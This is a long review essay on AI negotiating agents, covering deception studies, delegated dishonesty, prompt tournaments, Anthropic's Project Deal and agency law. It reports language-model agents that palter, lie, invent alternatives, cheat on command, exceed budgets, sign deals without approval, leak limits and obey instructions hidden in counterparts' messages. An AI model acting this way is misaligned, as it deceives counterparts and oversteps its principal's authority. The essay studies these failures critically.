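When the same model learned to play both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed, so the two sides together lost up to 14% of the surplus. The experiment tested only one small model with its reasoning switched off, so larger models may respond differently to the same reward.

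### Misleading, and getting nothing for it

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five models without extra training, and deception did not appear to benefit those models. In one version of the game, the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only the range that the seller's limit came from. Economic theory predicts that the better-informed side will usually take most of the surplus, but all five sellers got less than half.

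| Model playing both sides | Seller's honesty (0–4) | Buyer's trust (0–4) | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 29% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 28% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 41% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 42% | 58% |

(The shares for some models add up to less than 100% because a few negotiations failed.)

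On the honesty scale, 0 means an outright lie, 1 means paltering (misleading with technically true statements), and 2 means withholding information without lying. The typical informed seller paltered. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. Some sellers lied outright, such as a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that named a minimum about $1 above its real one.

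The buyers weren't especially suspicious. Most had trust scores between 2, meaning the agent weighs claims critically, and 3, meaning it tends to believe them without pushing back.

The sellers misled the buyers, who half believed them, but the buyers still did better, mostly because of the offers each side made. Buyers that didn't know the seller's limit opened near the bottom of the possible range, and in about two thirds of negotiations, the uninformed side opened with an offer the other side could never accept. Suppose a rice seller's limit could be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. A buyer that opens at $1.25 against a seller whose limit is $1.80 anchors the talks very low without knowing it. The sellers, which knew that a deal was possible, made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more.

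Removing GPT-5.2's messages cut the uninformed buyer's advantage by about half. The informed seller therefore did better when it couldn't talk, which suggests that its misleading messages weren't earning it money. When the buyer had the information instead, removing messages made little difference.

This result probably depends on the setup. Every pair in the experiment could make a profitable deal, which made conceding fairly safe. Each model also played only against itself. An informed seller that misled the buyer and also refused to concede might have done very well.

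Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar gap between what agents can infer and how they act. Their agents often worked out what the other side valued, but the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed either side's priorities. An agent has to use a counterpart's priorities before it can gain from faking its own, so the fixed-pie lie may be beyond many untrained agents even though they can tell simpler lies.

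Lying about the goods seems to pay better. In *Thinking Out Loud*, a 2026 study of lie detection in car sales, language-model sellers told to hide a fault got higher prices when no lie detector was monitoring them. Zhu and colleagues' finding that lying is associated with a slightly larger share is weaker evidence for this, and it doesn't separate the different kinds of lie.

### What the judges count as deception

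Language models did most of the judging in these experiments, and the choice of measure affects the results. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared five measures of deception with the ratings 20 people gave 60 conversations. Two of the measures count how often the judge considers a statement deceptive or false. The one that agreed best with people, with a correlation of 0.79, instead measures how far the listener's beliefs have moved from the truth.

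Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. The agent talks about how easy the house is for people with two cars, and the buyer's estimate rises to 90%. The buyer's error has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, so the conversation's score is 0.4 divided by the number of messages the agent sent. The measure detects paltering that a check for false sentences would miss, but it also counts an innocent misunderstanding as deception and doesn't penalize a blatant lie that the buyer sees through.

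Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight older models in four settings. In the runs with no instruction to deceive, the judge marked 40% of messages as deceptive when two agents bargained over a set of items, and 12% when an agent gave nutrition advice. Telling an agent to deceive made it more deceptive. Surprisingly, telling it to get the best result for itself made it less misleading in the bargaining game than it was without that instruction. In settings with vaguer goals, the same instruction could have the opposite effect.

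Asking for honesty wasn't reliable either. In the house-sale setting, one large Llama model told to be truthful still misled its listener more than a similar model without that instruction, though Google's Gemma did improve. Penalizing deception during training worked much better. A small Llama model trained this way scored 0.11 for misleading its listener, compared with 0.49 for the standard version, but its success at the task fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice, and the results vary a lot between conversations, but a principal might notice that the agent is a quarter less effective.

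Absolute rates of lying also depend on which model judges the negotiations. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second model, GLM 5.2, rescore theirs. It ranked the experiments in almost the same order as GPT-5.2 but found more outright lies, because it counted as lies some statements that GPT-5.2 counted as misleading. One of the researchers checked 20 negotiations by hand, which is too few to say which judge was right, so it's safer to compare lie rates within an experiment than between experiments.

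Bluffs about alternatives are easier to identify than misleading impressions. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented walk-away options they didn't have, with OpenAI's o4-mini the worst offender. A judge who can see the agent's instructions can confirm such a lie, but the counterpart usually can't.

### Does delegating make people less honest?

An agent may lie only when the person it represents wants it to, so that person's intentions matter too. Views differ on how delegating a negotiation affects people. One view is that they plan in advance, think more about fairness and give kinder instructions than they would follow if they were negotiating themselves. The opposing view is that distance makes them more comfortable with dishonesty.

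Celso de Melo and colleagues found in 2018 that people who programmed an agent to act for them treated others more fairly than people who dealt with others directly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked whether people would approve of lying, withholding information and manipulating the other side's emotions. Some participants answered for themselves, while others believed they were setting rules for an agent that would represent them. Inexperienced negotiators were more comfortable with deception when an agent would do it for them, while experienced negotiators accepted it either way.

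These findings are compatible. Someone can want a fair division and still let their agent bluff during the negotiation, especially if they expect the other side to bluff.

In an experiment with real money at stake, Mell and colleagues let participants program an agent, negotiate once, and then revise their agent's instructions. The opponent was presented as someone else's agent but was part of the experiment. People who had faced a tough opponent became much more willing to let their agent lie and manipulate emotions.

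The science writer Emma Young reports that, based on this, the researchers suggested agents should become more deceptive when talks get tough, and warned that "shying away from this during agent design could lead to unsatisfied users". That may be true, but the advice is worrying for a market full of agents. If each one lies in response to hard bargaining, a few hard bargainers could spread lying to people who would have preferred honesty. An agent can also respond to a tough opponent by conceding less, which requires no lies.

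The largest study of delegated dishonesty, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), had people report die rolls rather than negotiate. They rolled in private and were paid from 1 cent to 6 cents, according to the number they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

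| How people reported the rolls | Approximately how many were honest |
| --- | --- |
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | 75% |
| By choosing example data for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

People asked for lies more often the less explicit the request had to be. Someone who sets a dial to profit never has to write "when you see a 2, report a 6". The direction of the effect is clear, but the 15% probably understates honesty somewhat, because Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and someone might choose the second notch without meaning to request a lie.

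Most instructions to a negotiating agent will look more like the dial than the written rule. A candidate will probably tell their agent to "get the best package you can" and say nothing about whether it may invent a rival offer. But a die roll has one true answer and no counterpart who might also be bluffing, so we can't assume the same rates apply to negotiation.

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines for more. Of the human agents told to cheat fully, about half reported the rolls honestly despite a financial incentive to obey, while the language models overwhelmingly obeyed.

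Those models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Prohibitions reduced their cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective was a forceful ban on cheating at the specific task, placed in the user's message. A general request to behave ethically is easier to write but works less well. The agents also followed instructions to act honestly almost without exception, which is encouraging for negotiation.

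A dishonest principal may also face milder consequences. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022, *Hiding Behind Machines*) found that decision-makers who harmed others could avoid punishment more easily if they had delegated the decision to a machine rather than a person. The counterpart may blame the software, and the principal can truthfully say they never told it to lie.

### Is bluffing part of the game?

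Many negotiators would say that at least some of this deception isn't wrong. Albert Carr made the best-known case for that view in the 1960s in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, which compares business to poker. A poker player who bluffs hasn't cheated anyone, because everyone at the table knows that bets may be bluffs. Likewise, an employer that says "this is our final offer" is making a familiar move, and a sensible candidate will treat it as one.

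Plenty of evidence shows that practitioners deceive. *Was Machiavelli Right?* (Reilly, 2008) quotes the law professor Charles Craver, who tells workshops that he has never seen a legal negotiation in which both sides didn't lie. The American Bar Association's code for lawyers also allows puffery about price and value.

The argument relies on everyone knowing the rules of the game, but Reilly reports a survey that found disagreement and confusion even among lawyers about how truthful they have to be. It is also awkward to defend a bluff on the ground that nobody will believe it, because a bluff works only when someone does. If the candidate discounts every "final offer", the employer gains nothing by making one, and a candidate who takes it at face value hasn't accepted the convention.

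People who face a machine are particularly likely to be in that position. Unlike a poker player, who chooses to play, a customer who asks a company's chat assistant about a refund may not realise that a negotiation has started. The customer may have used similar assistants for years to look up facts. Even a customer who knows that the agent is bargaining may assume that software states its limits accurately, since the price listed on a website is usually the price charged.

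People don't play fair with machines either, but that doesn't justify an agent in bluffing people who haven't lied to it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person. Someone who invents a competing quote to get a discount from a bot is in a weak position to complain when the bot does the same, but even they haven't necessarily agreed to be lied to by a better liar.

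Reilly doubts that stricter ethical rules will ever be adopted or would work, and advises negotiators to learn to defend themselves. This is sensible advice for two lawyers, but it is less helpful to someone who negotiates a few times a year and faces an agent that can ask well-chosen questions, remember every answer and adjust what it says accordingly.

The poker defence works best for exaggerated claims about one's limit when both parties expect them, as two companies that have each sent an agent might. It is weaker for feigned priorities, such as falsely saying "flexibility matters most to us too". Hardly anyone expects such a statement to be a bluff, and if people learned to, they would lose one of the easiest ways to find a trade. The defence doesn't cover invented rules or hidden faults, because the counterpart needs the truth about those to know what they are agreeing to.

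An agent can protect its principal's limit without bluffing by declining to discuss it, but this works only if it declines consistently. If it refuses only when its principal can concede more and otherwise answers honestly, a counterpart who has dealt with it before will know that a refusal means there is room to move.

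## Does a ruthless agent or a stronger model get the better deal?

A principal who forbids lying still has to decide how aggressively the agent should bargain and which model to run it on. A competition led by researchers at MIT tested whether ruthlessness works against other AI agents by having people from around the world write the agents' instructions. Anthropic tested the choice of model on its own staff, without telling them which model they had.

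### A tournament of instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) based its competition on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which experts submitted strategies for playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Its entrants submitted prompts, or written instructions, for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and was first told to forget what it knew about negotiation and follow the entrant's advice, so differences between the agents came mainly from the prompts.

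In the first round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a used chair. Each agent faced every other agent in both roles, so it negotiated each case 392 times. The published paper covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). An early preprint reported about 120,000, roughly the number in the final round alone.

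The two contracts left room for logrolling. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points in each. It got 500 if the talks failed, whereas in the price cases it got nothing. The entrants knew that each agent would be judged on its own gain, the joint value, the counterpart's satisfaction and the number of messages it needed.

To compare styles, Vaccaro and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. A warm prompt tells the agent to be friendly and show empathy for the other side's needs. A dominant prompt tells it to press its own case, for example by opening high or pointing to its alternatives. A prompt can score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts and mostly agreed with the model's scores.

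An entry called "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. In one negotiation it asked $100 for a chair. The buyer replied that a local store had a similar one for $120 and asked for a price closer to that. Mr. Nice Guy came down to $90 and finally sold for $80.

### More deals on worse terms

Warm agents did better overall but worse in the negotiations that ended in a deal. The table shows how an agent's average result changed with 50 extra points of warmth.

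| Case | All negotiations | Completed deals only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Used chair | +$3 | −$1 (could be chance) |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

The two columns differ because many negotiations failed. The agents reached a deal in 63% to 75% of negotiations, depending on the case, and warm agents did so more often. A rental deal gave each side about 2,700 points on average, compared with 500 for no deal, so a few extra deals easily made up for slightly worse terms.

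Warm agents also created more joint value, but only because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warmth made no clear difference to the joint total, which varied little anyway. Completed employment contracts were worth about 4,290 points to the two sides combined, typically varying by less than 100. The prompts mostly affected whether the parties signed at all, so the competition provides little evidence about which instructions make an agent good at logrolling.

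More dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal over the chair or the employment contract. Dominance had no clear effect on the terms for the table or the rental contract.

One entrant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to win with ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because it reached so few deals. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did much better. Its instructions were to build rapport above all else, listen actively, and then use what it had learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal".

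Preparation helped too. The agent that earned the most points in the two contracts had been prompted to work out its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before the talks began. Its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating of any agent. Some other entrants had their agents try to extract a counterpart's private instructions.

Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so part of its apparent benefit may come from other features of the prompts. For example, agents that scored 50 points higher on warmth asked about one more question in every five messages. An entrant who thinks carefully about the other side's needs may also write better instructions in general.

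Entrants who competed in both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant for the final after seeing how they had ranked in the first round, even though warm agents had earned more in that round too. A market that gives people the agents they ask for may therefore supply agents that are more ruthless than is good for their users.

### When walking away costs little

Failing to reach a deal greatly lowered an agent's score in the competition. Suppose an average agent in the rental case reaches a deal 63% of the time and gets 2,720 points from each one. An agent rated 50 points higher on warmth gets 2,630 points per deal, but its higher overall result implies that it reaches a deal roughly 75% of the time. The warmer agent's advantage therefore depends on what each agent gets when talks fail.

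| Value of no deal | Average agent | Warmer agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 points | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| 2,000 points | 2,450 | 2,470 |
| 2,400 points | 2,600 | 2,570 |

The colder agent does better when the walk-away value is above about 2,160 points. This calculation is rough, because agents with a good alternative would probably bargain differently.

Failing to reach a deal also matters little when an agent can try someone else. The agent with the worst record in the chair case reached a deal only 40% of the time. If it had one chair to sell and could approach ten buyers in turn, it would sell the chair more than 99% of the time, probably at a good price. The competition couldn't reward this strategy because each negotiation was separate.

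The aggressive Bayesian program in Qian and colleagues' chip game could also tolerate frequent refusals, because it lost nothing when a swap was rejected. A company that haggles with thousands of customers is in much the same position, but a tenant who needs a flat by the end of the month has more to lose from a refusal.

In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the competition, says that someone with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold or disrespectful. Ruthlessness therefore backfires mainly against counterparts who have good alternatives, and it may work quite well against someone like a job candidate whose visa is about to expire.

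Newer agents may also change the trade-off between reaching more deals and getting better terms. Liang and Xu's agents almost always reached agreement with plain instructions, so warmth can't add many deals, and a principal may notice only the worse terms. A ruthless prompt might cause deadlocks again, but Liang and Xu didn't test one.

### What the satisfaction ratings measure

In the competition, the counterpart was another AI agent, which rated its satisfaction on a questionnaire about its outcome, the fairness of the process and the relationship. To see whether such ratings resemble people's, Vaccaro and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of 228 cases in which a person had negotiated and then answered the questionnaire. They asked the model to answer each time as that person. The model's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, so they accounted for about a third of the variation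 in people's ratings.

The ratings distinguished deals from failures much better than they distinguished good deals from bad ones. Completed deals averaged 5.6 or 5.7 out of 7 in every case. In the rental case, ratings of completed deals typically varied by only 0.2, while the points each side earned from them typically varied by about 375, so an agent that had done badly for its principal must have given much the same rating as one that had done well.

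By the time of the first preprint, 259 people had also completed 1,550 negotiations against the entrants' agents. That is about eight per agent, and Vaccaro and colleagues wanted at least 100 for a reliable ranking. They used people's ratings to support the agents' ratings, but their findings about who gets better terms come from negotiations between agents. The students' negotiations with GPT-5, in which they lost ground on price but held their own over several issues, remain better evidence of how people fare against a strong agent.

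### Four markets for the same belongings

The agents in the competition all used the same model but had different instructions. In Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, people chose their own instructions and Anthropic varied the model.

The participants were 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

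Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same employees and belongings. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The employees didn't know that the models differed or which market would count. Afterwards, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the all-Opus ones, and people exchanged the goods. The agents in that market had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

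Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents as both sellers and buyers. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical sale. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one mixed market, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65 in another. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

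These estimates are imperfect because the agents chose whom to trade with, even though Anthropic assigned the models at random. If Opus was better at spotting promising buyers, for instance, the estimates may overstate how well it haggled, though that skill would still help the person it represented.

If both the buyer and the seller move from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel out, and the estimates imply that the price changes by only 23 cents. People lost money to a stronger model because their own was weaker, so giving both sides the same model, even Haiku, would remove most of the loss. A stronger model might still help both sides by finding more deals.

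### Did anyone notice?

The employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The fairness averages may hide some complaints. If the scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, ratings from a Haiku user who overpaid and one who sold too cheaply would move the average in opposite directions. The average could then stay close to 4 even if both users noticed they got a bad deal.

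Anthropic also showed people their results from all four markets and asked them to rank these. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This doesn't rule out a real preference for Opus. Even if 70% of people preferred it, a sample of 28 would fail to show a statistically significant preference about half the time. Participants were also ranking everything they had bought and sold, and someone who liked their purchases might not have minded paying a few dollars more.

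The disadvantage seems to have been hard to see, even for people who could see their results from the other markets. In an ordinary market, sellers can't see what their bike would have sold for with a different agent.

### Asking for ruthlessness

Some of the employees asked for a tough negotiator, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another employee wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive negotiation.

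Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had stated asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 and could be chance. Aggressive sellers' items weren't significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

Anthropic doubts that the agents were ignoring instructions. One employee's agent talked throughout like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, as he had asked. But adopting a speaking style is easier than judging when to hold out for another $5, so this is weak evidence that the agents could follow instructions to bargain hard. The study also had only 69 people, who chose their own instructions, so it could have missed a modest effect. Project Swap later assigned ruthlessness at random, and ruthless agents gained almost nothing there either.

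Instructions do matter. Liang and Xu told their agents how much each side would lose from delay, and these instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. The model, the type of buyer and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%. Both agents knew what each side would lose, so the agent with less to lose from delay had a reason to hold out and its counterpart had a reason to give in.

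An instruction to be aggressive contains no such reason. It changes the agent's manner and perhaps its opening price, but not what either side loses by waiting. Liang and Xu point out that a company can tell its agent to bargain as if it were more patient than the company is, although the best level of patience to set depends on the model and on whether the agent is buying or selling.

They also qualify Anthropic's result about stronger models. When two OpenAI models of different strength negotiated, swapping their roles as buyer and seller shifted about 17 percentage points of the surplus toward the stronger model's side. But when the models came from different companies, general ability didn't reliably predict which would get more. Project Deal compared Opus and Haiku, which come from the same company, so it may make a stronger model's advantage look more dependable than it is.

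### A weak agent in a shop

The gap could matter more when a person buys from a business. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget.

To measure the loss from a mismatch, they first put DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers in their tests, on both sides. They then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models.

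| Weaker agent | As the buyer, paid | As the seller, received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% more | 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

The seller's loss is larger than it looks, because these are percentages of the sale price. If a dealer paid $80 for an item that a strong agent would sell for $100, a 14% lower price would cut the dealer's profit from $20 to $6. The buyer's 2% may also be more than it sounds, since on a $300,000 house it would be $6,000.

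The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. If this holds generally, a better agent won't help a shopper much against a strong seller. But Project Deal found similar effects for buyers and sellers, so the difference may arise because only the seller knew the cost in this setup.

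Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker models, exceeded its principal's budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with at most 3% for the stronger models. Some agents with budgets above the retail price paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller's agent asked early in the conversation how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent answered, despite an instruction not to reveal its budget unless necessary, and the seller's agent then based its offer on that figure.

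Larger budgets also made agents bargain less hard. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points lower in the most generous budget setting than in the tightest. A wealthy principal who tells the agent their full budget may therefore pay more than a poorer one.

Hard bargaining had a drawback here too. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale, but it completed so few sales that its total profit was unimpressive. GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit by getting good prices while still closing deals.

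All of these models are now old, and the stronger ones in the study never paid more than the retail price. But principals won't always use the newest model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues worry about people who use a small model on their own phone to bargain with a large merchant that runs a powerful one in a data centre.

### Is an unnoticed disadvantage exploitation?

Suppose the $38 bike sale had happened in an ordinary market, where the seller had a weak agent, the buyer had a strong one, and the seller left satisfied. Whether the buyer exploited the seller would depend on whether the seller consented, whether the buyer took advantage of a weakness, and what the outcome was.

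The seller's consent is probably valid if the buyer's agent said nothing false. People don't normally have to tell the other side how good their lawyer is, and there seems little reason for a buyer to have to disclose which model they use. The answer changes if a marketplace supplies both agents and secretly gives one customer a weaker one. That customer would be relying on a false belief about the service, although the marketplace would be to blame and the buyer might not know. Anthropic kept the models secret in Project Deal, but no employee lost money by getting Haiku, because only deals from an all-Opus market counted.

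The charge of taking advantage of a weakness fits better, because a seller who can't see that the other agent is stronger can't guard against it. But it matters how the stronger agent gets its result. If it bargains the same way with everyone and does better against Haiku, it resembles a skilled chess player. If it detects that the other agent is weak and adjusts its tactics, it is closer to Locke's anchor seller, who raised the price for a captain in distress. An agent that asks for the buyer's budget because weak agents tend to reveal it, and then charges more than the list price, is clearly taking advantage of a weakness.

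Project Deal provides a rare benchmark for judging outcomes, which is the price of the same item when the agents are well matched. If the fair price of the bike is $65, a seller who gets $38 receives 42% less than that, a serious loss by most standards. The average difference of $2.68 is harder to call exploitation, because people who sell second-hand goods without an agent probably misjudge the price by that much all the time.

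A small loss to the other side in each deal can add up to a large gain for a company that makes thousands of deals. If the company has measured how much more its agent gets from people with weak agents, it knows, or ought to know, where the extra money comes from. It would then meet Ferguson's condition that an exploiter believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other side.

Customers' satisfaction can't protect them from a bad deal, because they judge the deal against what they expected, not against what a better agent would have got. A negotiator can also influence the satisfaction rating directly. Therapist 2.0 left its counterparts satisfied while following instructions to take as much as it could, and Gratch and colleagues found that people trusted a liar as much as an honest negotiator. If companies rewarded their agents for good ratings, the agents could learn to charm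 customers instead of treating them fairly.

Low ratings are more useful than high ratings, which don't show that the terms were good. A company should investigate low ratings because they can reveal rudeness or repeated deadlocks.

### Cheap representation or a wider gap?

Rich people and large organisations have always been able to pay someone to negotiate for them, while most tenants, job candidates and small traders have had to negotiate alone. The hopeful view is that AI agents change this by making representation almost free. Based on the prices and text lengths that Vaccaro and colleagues report, a rental negotiation cost less than a fifth of a cent on GPT-4o-mini and about 2 cents on the larger GPT-4o. Both amounts are tiny compared with a year's rent, so price alone shouldn't keep many people from using the better model.

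Agents also make it worthwhile to negotiate deals that are too small for a person's time. In Project Deal, people sold things that might otherwise have stayed in a closet, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Walmart uses automated agents to negotiate with suppliers that its staff couldn't deal with individually. A small supplier could get to negotiate terms that would otherwise be fixed, or could face a much tougher opponent than a busy purchasing manager.

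The pessimistic view is that having an agent matters less than how good it is compared with the other side's. When price is the only issue, one side's better agent gains money at the other side's expense, so people have to keep upgrading to stay level. A company can spread the cost of testing prompts and models over thousands of deals, while a tenant signs a lease about once a year. The tenant may also never learn that they need a better agent. Someone who can't tell that their agent lost $2.68 on a sale has little reason to pay for a better one, so competition between providers may not close the gap.

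Giving everyone the same model wouldn't make them equal either. Liang and Xu cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which different people wrote prompts for the same model. The results depended heavily on who wrote the prompt, and using agents amplified the differences between people.

In the job offer, both views can be right at once.

| Who negotiates | Candidate | Employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
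| Both for themselves, splitting every issue | 50 | 50 |
| Two equally strong agents | 70 | 70 |
| A weaker agent for the candidate, with a moderate disadvantage | 56 | 76 |
| A weaker agent for the candidate, with a severe disadvantage | 42 | 82 |

With a moderate disadvantage, the candidate gains 6 points compared with the even split and the employer gains 26, which opens a 20-point gap between them. With a severe disadvantage, the candidate would have done better without any agents. Whether the candidate benefits depends on how much joint value the agents add and how much of it the stronger agent takes.

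The evidence that stronger models get better deals is firmer than the evidence that cheap AI representation helps people, partly because researchers have studied the first question more. Project Deal compared Haiku users with Opus users, but nobody in it haggled for themselves. A Haiku user may have done a few dollars worse on a bike than an Opus user but still better than they would have done alone.

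## What rules could keep an agent loyal to its client and fair to the other side?

The seller whose weak agent accepts $38 for a bike is in much the same position as someone with a bad lawyer. People have long hired others to bargain for them, so the law already has rules about what a representative owes the client and may do to the other side.

### What human representatives owe

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Their central duty is loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a buyer sent to get 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The buyer can't bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. Representatives must also stay within their authority. If the principal allows $100 for an overnight delivery and the representative spends $150,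 the representative may have to pay the extra $50. If the instructions don't specify something, such as which courier to use, the representative may do what they reasonably believe the task requires.

Some professions require more of their members, as when an American stockbroker must pass a licensing exam and seek the best available price for a client. Colliander reports that Anthropic makes this comparison in its account of Project Swap.

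Representatives owe the other side much less than they owe their clients. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, a lawyer acting for a client must not tell other people anything the lawyer knows to be false about the law or about a material fact. The lawyer must also disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality prevents it. Hope Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, says the rule "permits a degree of guile". Under an official comment to the rule, estimates of price or value in a negotiation ordinarily don't count, by convention, as statements of material fact. According to a summary by the legal website Ezel, neither do a party's statements about what it would settle for.

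Under the comments published by the Kansas Courts, a lawyer generally has no duty to tell the other side relevant facts, but a lawyer who repeats a client's statement knowing it is false can be guilty of misrepresentation. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* distinguishes bluffing from specific, checkable falsehoods, such as misstating a cost or citing evidence that doesn't exist.

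| What the employer's lawyer might do in the job offer | Probable result under Rule 4.1 |
| --- | --- |
| Say the employer won't raise the salary, when it would | Allowed |
| Say that flexibility matters most to the employer too | Probably allowed, as a statement about what it would settle for |
| Say nothing about closing the office in the spring | Allowed, unless silence assists a fraud |
| Invent a company rule against home working | Forbidden |

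The second row shows a weakness in the rule. Faking a priority can hide the 70/70 trade, yet under the convention it probably counts the same as an ordinary bluff about price.

### What carries over to software

An engineer can build loyalty, limits on authority and confidentiality into an agent. The penalties that enforce these duties on human agents don't carry over, because software can't pay a fine or lose a licence. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether the deploying organisation, the AI provider or the person who wrote the instructions should be held responsible for a bad deal. Courts have started to decide easier cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about fares.

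Users have weaker protection against their own agents. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that fiduciary duty, the strict loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 but buys it for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human representative who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

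In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. Colliander and the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), both summarise the report. According to a person familiar with the work, Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. It wants agents to be sceptical of other agents without becoming paranoid, and is weighing how often they should consult their users. Another person said the company had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment.

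In *Faithful Delegates?*, Dylan Liu (2026) tested how well agents keep to such a mandate. Each agent negotiated for a simulated person over something like a refund, a medical bill or a rental deposit. The mandate set two values. The agent could accept a deal at or above the higher value without asking, had to ask first about deals between the two, and could never accept a deal below the lower one. For the job candidate, this might mean signing anything worth at least 60 points, asking about deals worth 40 to 60, and refusing anything below 40.

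In 92% of the test cases, a carefully written conventional program got the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The 17 language models did so in between 6% and 75% of cases.

| What the agent did wrong | Range across the 17 models |
| --- | --- |
| Agreed to terms below the principal's limit | 1–26% of cases |
| Signed a deal or shared a document without the required approval | 2–23% |
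| Told the counterpart the principal's limit | 2–80% |
| Obeyed an instruction hidden in the counterpart's message | 5–57% of cases with such an instruction |

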